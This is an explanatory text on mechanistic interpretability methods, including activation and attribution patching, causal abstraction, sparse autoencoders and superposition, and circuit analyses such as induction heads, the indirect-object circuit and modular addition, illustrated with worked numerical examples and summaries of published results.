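A component with a negative slope γ acts as a counterweight. Of 81 later components in four models, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the effects of other doses fairly well. If the components had switched on only after serious damage, their contributions would have stayed flat and then jumped. But the experiments cover only one true-or-false task, and the researchers chose components whose output directions correspond to words about truth. It isn't clear, then, how much compensation elsewhere has the same cause.

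### Activation patching, with an example

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a chosen input, so the new value is at least one that the network really produces. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The capital of France is", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The capital of Italy is".
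3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one, and let the later layers recompute.
4. Measure how far the output has moved back towards the clean answer.

If M is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", then

patch score = (M patched − M corrupted) / (M clean − M corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the score can also rise above 1 if the patch overshoots the clean result, or fall below 0 if it pushes the output the wrong way.

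Take a toy model with three components. A and C read the prompt, and B reads A:

B = ReLU(A − 3)

M = A + 2B + C − 4

On the clean prompt, A is 4, B is 1 and C is 2, so M = 4 and the model answers "Paris". On the corrupted prompt all three are 0, so M = −4 and it answers "Rome".

| Patched component | M after patching | Patch score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 2 + 0 − 4 = 2 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 + 2 + 0 − 4 = −2 | 0.25 |
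| C | 0 + 0 + 2 − 4 = −2 | 0.25 |

The scores add up to 1.25 because patching A also changes B, so B's share counts twice. Path patching separates the routes by letting a new activation reach only some of the later components. If the output receives the clean A but B still receives the corrupted one, M rises to 0, for a score of 0.5. If only B receives the clean A, M rises to −2, for a score of 0.25. Researchers repeat this test over many paths to trace a circuit.

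Copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether a component is necessary. If either of two components is enough to produce "Paris", corrupting one at a time doesn't change the output, so the test misses both. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run would find both.

### Attribution patching, the 1989 estimate again

A large model has far too many neurons to patch one at a time. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together by multiplying each change in activation by a slope:

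estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × ∂M/∂(activation)

*AtP* (2024) notes that this estimate takes only two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. Mozer and Smolensky used the same estimate. Their measure was the error E, the old activation was the unit's output o, and the new one was zero, so the formula gives −o × ∂E/∂o. Because the dial α multiplies o, this equals −∂E/∂α.

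It also fails in the same way. On the corrupted prompt in the toy model, B is off and would stay off if A increased slightly, so the slope for A is 1. The estimated effect of patching in the clean value is therefore 4 × 1 = 4, but M actually rises by 6. On the clean prompt, B is on, so the slope is 1 + 2 = 3. The estimated effect of replacing A with its corrupted value is −4 × 3 = −12, twice the true effect of −6.

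Errors of this size occur in real models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with true patching effects for connections in a language model and found a weak relationship (R² = 0.27), with the estimates about twice as large as the true effects. Later corrections apparently keep the basic method. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-derivative term, as Le Cun and colleagues had done when pruning weights. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, so patching a few components exactly may correct most of it.

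### Finding where a fact is does not show where to edit it

Patching seemed to offer a way to find and change facts a model had learned. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues added noise to the name of a subject, such as a landmark, and restored the model's internal states one at a time. Restoring certain middle layers recovered the fact most often, so they edited the weights in those layers to make the model give a different answer.

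Peter Hase and colleagues tested this reasoning in 2023 and found that the patching results did not help predict which layer would be best to edit. Edits often worked in layers where patching had shown little sign of the fact.

The toy model shows how this can happen. C accounts for only a quarter of the difference between the prompts, but an edit that makes C write 5 instead of 0 on the Italian prompt raises M from −4 to 1, and the model then answers "Paris". Patching measures what a component normally contributes, while an edit can make it contribute in a way it never did before. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the original fact, and Hase's result doesn't show that the patching results were wrong.

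### Causal abstraction

A patch score shows that a component matters, but not what it represents. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks from 2021 onwards, tests a specific proposal about that. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher proposes that it follows this algorithm:

s = a + b

output = s + c

The researcher picks a part of the network that might hold s, the sum of the first two numbers, and runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 7. The researcher then copies that part's activation from the second run into the first. If the part holds s and the network adds the third number, c, to it, then s changes from 3 to 9 while c stays at 3, and the network should output 12, which is not the right answer to either sum. A different output would suggest a different explanation.

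| Output after the swap | What the result suggests about the swapped part |
|---|---|
| 6 | It has no effect on this sum |
| 12 | It holds a + b |
| 13 | It holds b + c |
| 16 | It holds the whole sum |

One match could be luck, so researchers repeat the swap on many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

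The variable s may not have its own neuron. For this case, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes distributed alignment search, which rotates the activation vector, swaps a few of the new coordinates and rotates the vector back. Training adjusts the rotation until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. This can find a variable in any direction, but the researcher has searched for a swap that gives the desired result.

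### Swaps that succeed for the wrong reason

Copying part of an activation vector can produce a combination that no input would. If a layer represents France as (1, 0) and Italy as (0, 1), copying only France's first number into the Italian run gives (1, 1). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies this problem. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), such abnormal activations are common across patching methods. Some are harmless because the unusual part doesn't affect later layers, but others trigger computations that normal inputs never use.

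Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 how patching a direction can mislead researchers. Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is 1 for France and −1 for Italy, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but the model would answer "Paris" if it rose to 1. A patch along the diagonal direction (1, 1) replaces only the part of the vector on that line. Replacing Italy's part with France's adds (1, 1) to Italy's vector, (−1, 0), and gives (0, 1). The model then answers "Paris", so the diagonal seems to represent the country, even though neither number explains the model's normal answers.

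Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a patch isn't necessarily misleading just because it partly uses directions that have no effect on later layers, since a real representation may overlap with those directions. In the example, patching p and q separately would show the problem, because copying either one from the French run changes nothing.

The danger grows as researchers place fewer restrictions on the map between activations and algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without any restrictions, almost any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The main conditions are that every layer still distinguishes all possible inputs and can lead to every possible output. An unrestricted map can do the algorithm's calculations itself. In the addition example, it could recover a, b and c from the activations,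 calculate the result of the swap, and choose activations that make the later layers output that number.

The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but their experiments also tested language models with random, untrained weights. On sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana", these models reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy with a flexible map. With linear maps, only the trained model came close. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, but these results show that training can find maps that work on new inputs.

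Restricting the map to linear functions is therefore necessary, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found that it isn't enough. They tested a rule that English doesn't have, in which a male subject takes "is" and a female subject takes "are". Using a nearly pure rotation, they found a direction in Pythia-1b that appeared to implement this rule. The map had linked a direction that distinguishes men from women with another that changes the number of the verb. Both directions exist in the model, but the model doesn't use one to set the other.

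The same thing happened with a more plausible rule, carrying in addition. In 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits add up to 11, so the algorithm carries one to the tens. Replacing this carry with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer to 81. In Llama-3.1-8B, the map made such swaps work with high accuracy. But when Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two-dimensional space the map had found, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random spaces of the same size left it at about 99.1%. They also built maps that used the carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no correct method of addition would do. The removal alone would be less convincing, because other parts of the model might have compensated.

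## Splitting activations into sparse features

Causal abstraction can test a variable only after a researcher has proposed it. A sparse autoencoder produces a long list of candidate features from the activations alone, and researchers then work out what each one represents. The main reason to expect such features is superposition, the proposal that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by using directions that overlap slightly.

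### Coarse coding and sparse coding

In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart described coarse coding, in which each unit responds to a wide range of values and the combination of active units narrows the value down. Suppose unit A responds to positions from 0 to 4, B to positions from 2 to 6, and C to positions from 4 to 8. An object at 3 turns on only A and B, which places it between 2 and 4. The three units can tell four such ranges apart. But objects at 1 and 5 together turn on all three units, and so do objects at 3 and 7, so the code works only if few objects appear at once.

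Bruno Olshausen and David Field (1996) applied a similar idea to photographs. They searched for a set of small image patterns from which they could rebuild patches of natural scenes, using only a few patterns for each patch. The patterns they found resembled the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex. Barez and colleagues write the general problem as

h ≈ Dz, with few non-zero entries in z

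where h is the data, the columns of D are the patterns, and z gives the amount of each. D usually has more columns than h has numbers, so many different z could produce the same h. The requirement that z be sparse narrows the choice.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that ordinary training can produce superposition. Their network compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h and then tries to recover the list:

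h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The i-th column of W is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the feature's importance. When five features of differing importance were usually active and h had two dimensions, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were equally important and each was active only 5% of the time, the network stored all five, with directions that formed a regular pentagon.

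Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, so their overlap (the cosine of the angle) is 0.31. Non-neighbouring directions are 144° apart, so their overlap is −0.81. If every direction has length 1 and an active feature has the value 1, the outputs before the bias and the ReLU are as follows.

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
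| 1 only | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When only feature 1 is active, the ReLU sets the two negative outputs to zero, which is their correct value. A small negative bias reduces the two outputs of 0.31. It also lowers the output for feature 1, but slightly longer direction vectors compensate for this. Without the ReLU, the negative outputs would also be errors, and a linear network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

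When features 1 and 3 are both active, the largest output is for feature 2, which is off. This mistake does little harm if it is rare. Two or more features are active in only 2.3% of inputs when each is active 5% of the time, compared with 81% of inputs when each is active half the time.

The toy model shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), a version trained with 1,000 features of unequal frequency represented the more frequent features better, and represented most features either almost fully or not at all. Barez and colleagues caution that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because neurons can become polysemantic even when a layer has enough room for every feature. In the 2026 case for reading neurons directly, the objections to superposition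 mainly concern image models and MLP neurons, whereas many sparse autoencoders work on the residual stream.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Older sparse coding methods search for a new z for every h, which is too slow for the activations of a large language model. A sparse autoencoder trains an encoder to calculate z in one step and a decoder to rebuild the activation:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

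ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The model under study stays fixed. Training adjusts only the autoencoder's weights and biases, to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity in z, with strength λ. Column i of W_dec is the direction of feature i, and zᵢ is that feature's activation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on a residual stream of 2,304 numbers, using 500 million tokens of text.

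In the pentagon example, the vector (1, 0) can be reconstructed exactly from feature 1 with an activation of 1, or from features 2 and 5 with activations of 1.62 each, since their vertical parts cancel. The penalty is λ for the first reconstruction and 3.24λ for the second, so training favours the single feature.

Researchers usually fix the length of each decoder column at 1. Otherwise training could halve every activation and double every column, which would reduce the penalty without making z sparser. The penalty also makes activations too small. If a feature's correct activation is 1, the loss (1 − z)² + λz is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. Top-k autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries of z. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature and set any activation below it to zero.

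Training produces directions without labels, so researchers usually label them by adapting OpenAI's 2023 method for neurons. A language model writes a description of each direction, and researchers score the description by how well it predicts the direction's activations.

Steering tests whether the feature also affects what the model writes. In the procedure that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe, the researcher sets one feature's activation z_f to a chosen value α, decodes the result, and adds back the original reconstruction error. Everything else cancels out, leaving

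h′ = h + (α − z_f) d_f

where d_f is the feature's decoder column. If raising a supposed baseball feature makes the model write about baseball, the label has some causal support.

### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons in a small one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. The median feature scored 12 out of 14 for interpretability, while the median neuron scored 0.

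In 2024, researchers applied the method to larger models. Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. When they greatly amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude mentioned the bridge when answering unrelated questions. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a top-k autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Both teams showed that the method could run on the largest models of the time and find many recognisable features, but neither team compared it with simpler methods for the same tasks.

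A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point, not the computation that produced them. A transcoder instead uses the input to an MLP to predict the MLP's output:

h_out ≈ W_dec z + b_dec, where z = ReLU(W_enc h_in + b_enc)

In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones, which makes circuits easier to trace. For a model with L layers, the transcoder needs L(L + 1)/2 decoders, or 351 for 26 layers. A crosscoder uses one shared z to reconstruct the activations of several layers, or of two different models, so that researchers can see which features the layers or models share.

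### What the reconstruction leaves out

To measure what an autoencoder misses, researchers replace the activations h with the reconstruction ĥ, run the rest of the model, and see how much worse its predictions become. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a common score that divides the rise in loss by the rise caused by replacing the activations with zeros. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.4 with the reconstruction and 10 with zeros. The ratio is 0.4/8, or 5%, so a researcher could report that the autoencoder recovers 95% of the loss. That figure makes the reconstruction seem better than it is, because the model barely works with zeros, and a rise from 2.0 to 2.4 is large for a language model.

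In a more demanding comparison, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's real activations with reconstructions and found that it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Errors also accumulate across layers. Barez and colleagues report that replacing every MLP in an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders left its top prediction unchanged on only about 50% of prompts. Researchers can make the modified model match the original exactly on a given prompt by adding correction terms and keeping the original attention patterns, but the features don't explain the corrections or the attention patterns.

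### Absorbed, split and unstable features

The sparsity penalty can also distort the features. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words that start with S is active on most such words but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of the S feature's direction.

The penalty favours this. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two parts at right angles, each of length 1, one for the initial S and one for the word. Two separate features would incur a penalty of 2λ, while a single feature along the diagonal would have an activation of √2 and incur a penalty of about 1.41λ. Someone who used the initial-S feature to detect words starting with S would then miss "short" for no apparent reason. Researchers can find such misses by looking for inputs where a linear probe detects the property but the feature is off.

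Features also split as the autoencoder grows. A feature for "bank" might split usefully into one for investment banks and another for river banks, or it might split into redundant features that each respond to the word in any context. The number of features therefore depends partly on the autoencoder's size, so 34 million is not a count of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Barez and colleagues report that even autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same data but from different random starting weights, often share fewer than half their features. Frequent features with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare ones vary much more. This matters for safety, where the behaviour of interest may be rare.

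Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find the right features by using artificial activations whose features were known. They built the activations, which had 100 dimensions, from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variation. The top-k design recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, the top-k design recovered 99.9%, which shows that the data contained enough information to find them. The other three recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variation, so a good reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

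### Plausible features from random networks

Heap and colleagues ran a control like the earlier one for saliency maps. They trained top-k autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active. Scores were similar for the trained and random versions of the larger models. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, scores fell to about chance.

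The descriptions of the random models' features may have been correct, because even an untrained transformer passes on information about which token it received, and an autoencoder can pick that up. Features from random models usually responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, whereas features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens. The autoencoders therefore found something that training had added, but the interpretability score did not measure it. A high average score shows that people can describe the features, but the features may not reflect anything the model learned.

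Korznikov and colleagues instead froze or restricted parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. On real language models, the restricted autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

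However, training can still change a direction a lot while keeping its cosine with the starting point at 0.8 or above. The direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a useful feature at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. So these results show that standard scores change little even when a feature's direction has large errors, not that random directions work as well as learned ones.

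### Comparisons with simple methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. One of the simplest, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it and uses the result as the concept's direction.

For steering, a language model gave each response separate ratings from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero. For detection, the researchers measured AUC.

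| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | – |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

The last two rows suggest that poor feature labels explain much of the failure at detection. Using labelled examples to choose features raised AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, so the autoencoder often had a suitable feature with a different label. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, and choosing features this way did not improve steering.

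In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders help detect harmful requests of unfamiliar kinds. They expected an advantage because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data. They trained probes on requests disguised with some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and tested them on requests disguised with others. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect. A probe on a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Further training the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap.

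Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, so the reconstructions had lost information relevant to this task. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple methods matched sparse autoencoders on several tasks. Adding autoencoder probes to a combination of ordinary probes gave no consistent improvement.

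### The case for discovery

Jørgensen and Hansen responded to AxBench by labeling features better, matching them to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On several of the sites, steering with these features scored about as well as AxBench's result for LoRA, but below prompting. Because they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags for each site, their result shows that some features steer well, but not that an autoencoder has a good feature for any concept a user wants. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model that is more useful for checking a label than for running a product.

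A broader reply is that these comparisons test the wrong use of sparse autoencoders. They start with a concept that researchers can already name and illustrate, which is what supervised methods need. Barez and colleagues recommend supervised methods in such cases and sparse autoencoders for exploration, when nobody knows what to look for. For example, Smith and colleagues learned from autoencoder features that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and removed these differences before comparing the probes. Without that correction, the linear probes might have relied on the formatting. agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, considers the turn against the method an overcorrection.

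Discovery is the stronger argument for using sparse autoencoders. Unstable or badly labelled features do less harm there, because researchers can check a suggested feature by other means. But fewer controlled comparisons support this argument, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could also uncover accidental patterns in datasets. An auditor also cannot conclude that a model lacks a feature for deception because the autoencoder did not find one.

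### Decomposing weights and training sparse models

In 2025 Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed splitting a network's weights instead of its activations. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. In a later version, each piece of a weight matrix is the product of one column and one row. For example,

[1 2; 1 −2] = [1 0; 1 0] + [0 2; 0 −2]

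where a semicolon separates the rows. The first piece uses only the first input and the second piece only the second, so on the input (5, 0) the second piece contributes nothing. In real networks the division is harder to see. The method therefore trains a predictor of which pieces matter for each input, shrinks the others by random amounts, and checks that the output stays the same.

Unlike an autoencoder, this method reproduces the original weights if its pieces add up correctly, and it describes what the network does to activations as well as what they contain. The first tests used small networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. More than one split can add up to the original weights, so researchers have to remove pieces to test whether a particular split is meaningful.

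Another approach is to train the model to be sparse from the start. An early attempt in 2022 used an activation function called SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax value across the layer. Inputs of 4, 1 and 1 become about 3.64, 0.05 and 0.05, so one neuron dominates. More neurons became interpretable, but the model still kept mixed information in the small activations, which a later rescaling step amplified.

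Weight-sparse training restricts the connections instead. After each training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until fewer than 1% remained in some models. Each neuron then had few inputs, and the circuits for particular tasks became much smaller. At a fixed size, sparser models were easier to interpret but less capable. Making the models larger improved this trade-off, but Barez and colleagues report that it is still difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Training a sparse model also takes much more computation than training an ordinary one.

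## Tracing an algorithm through the network's parts

Sparse autoencoders and weight decomposition identify a network's parts but don't explain how those parts produce its answers. A circuit explanation names the parts involved in a task, describes how they connect, and explains why together they produce the right answer. Researchers could read such an explanation from the weights of the 1986 symmetry network. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, treat a network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as edges. A circuit is then a subset of the nodes and edges that carries out one coherent computation. In practice, nodes can also be learned features or whole attention heads, each of which contains nearly 200,000 weights in GPT-2 Small, so the sizes of circuits from different studies aren't directly comparable.

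### Curve detectors and induction heads

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues found some of the first circuits in a modern network by reading the weights of InceptionV1. Some of its neurons respond to curves in a particular orientation, and they take their input from simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers. At each position along the curve, the earlier detectors whose angle matches the curve there excite the neuron, and those with the opposite angle inhibit it. Neurons that respond to other orientations have the same pattern of weights, rotated. Cammarata's team later wrote such weights by hand and got neurons that behaved much like the trained ones.

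In a transformer, a circuit also has to describe where attention heads look, because that changes with the text. Take the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model should continue with "Sally". Two heads in different layers can do this:

1. At each position, a previous-token head writes information about the preceding token into the residual stream. At "Sally", the stream now also records that "Aunt" came just before.
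2. At the second "Aunt", an induction head's query matches keys at positions where the preceding token was "Aunt", so the head attends to "Sally".
3. The induction head copies "Sally" to the current position, which raises its score as the next token.

Researchers test for induction heads by repeating a sequence of random tokens. A head that still finds the right token can't be relying on familiar phrases.

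### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a longer computation. GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A simple method would be to list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The researchers worked backwards from the output with path patching, using activations from sentences with three unrelated names, and found heads for each step:

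- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record where it was. Induction heads do the same job here.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) act at the end of the sentence. They collect this record and alter the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

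The record consists mostly of a position, not a name. Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs that duplicate-token and induction heads produced on sentences with the names in other positions. This reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect.

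The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, the preference for the right name was still 87% of its normal size. But removing every name-mover head lowered it by only 5%, because backup heads took over. The researchers then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently, and the largest difference they found was 87% of the normal preference. The circuit therefore describes the model's usual behaviour well but leaves out other ways the model can reach the answer. The researchers did not explain the MLPs, which they left in place, although the model fails at the task without the later ones.

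The circuit predicted a weakness in GPT-2 Small. If the model rules out names that occur twice, adding a sentence that repeats "Mary" should cause more errors. With such a sentence, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without it. Adding a sentence that repeated "John" instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra length didn't cause the errors.

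### Modular addition, step by step

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) chose a task that allows a much fuller explanation. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17.

The network places the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle, as on a clock face, and adds angles. It uses several circles, each with its own frequency k, which sets the angle between one number and the next at k/113 of a full turn. Training settled on k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With w = 2πk/113, the steps are:

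1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine them using two trigonometric identities:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The output weights compare the result with every candidate answer c:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

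4. The score of c is the sum of these values over the five frequencies.

On the circle for k = 14, the number 50 lies at 70.1° and 80 at −31.9°. Their cosines are 0.341 and 0.849, and their sines are 0.940 and −0.528. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528 ≈ 0.79 and a sine of 0.940 × 0.849 − 0.341 × 0.528 ≈ 0.62. These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, the angle of 17 on the same circle.

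The table gives the values from step 3 for four candidates, with equal weight for each frequency.

| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

For the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so every cosine is 1. A single frequency isn't enough. At k = 14, for example, 17 and 25 are hard to tell apart, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn come to 112/113, almost a full turn. The other frequencies separate the two numbers, and no wrong candidate scores higher than 33 does.

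Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. Sums of these cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network's performance much worse, while removing all the others lowered the loss by 70%. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using waves of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. The evidence is about as strong as for the symmetry network, although the formula is an idealisation that leaves out some noise in the network.

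### Why the network generalised late

The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs). This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. To measure restricted loss, they kept only the five key frequencies in the network's output. To measure excluded loss, they removed those five frequencies and tested the network on its training pairs. A memorised table of answers should be spread over all frequencies, so removing five would have little effect on it. The network's training had three phases.

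| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The general algorithm was therefore forming for thousands of epochs before accuracy on unseen pairs rose. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to the memorised solution, which adds noise that interferes with the general one until cleanup removes it. Weight decay drives the cleanup because the general solution works with smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, these networks didn't generalise.

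However, nobody could have used these measures to predict the jump, because calculating them requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. They also apply only to this task.

### A different algorithm for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes to the network can lead it to learn a different algorithm. The algorithm described above, which they call the Clock, has to multiply the two inputs' cosines and sines, and attention helps with that. When they made attention constant, so that the network added its two inputs, it learned the Pizza algorithm, which uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle.

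An ordinary 12-hour clock shows how this works. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to find the line on which the midpoint lies. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. Both 5 + 11 = 4 and 1 + 7 = 8 have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines cross. The two algorithms' scores for a candidate c differ accordingly:

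Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. On single circles from the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The network compensates for pairs where this factor is small by combining circles with different frequencies. Accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three.

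Many networks used neither algorithm. Zhong and colleagues varied the width and attention strength of one-layer transformers, and only 34% of the resulting networks had embeddings that formed circles. Among networks with two to four layers, at most 12% did. A complete explanation of one network is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both solve the same task perfectly.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues instead that Clock and Pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several partial clues. In the table for 50 + 80, each frequency leaves several candidates nearly tied, and only the combination singles out 17. Both positions can be right, because the networks share a strategy but carry it out with different operations. That difference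 matters for predicting which inputs a damaged network will get wrong.

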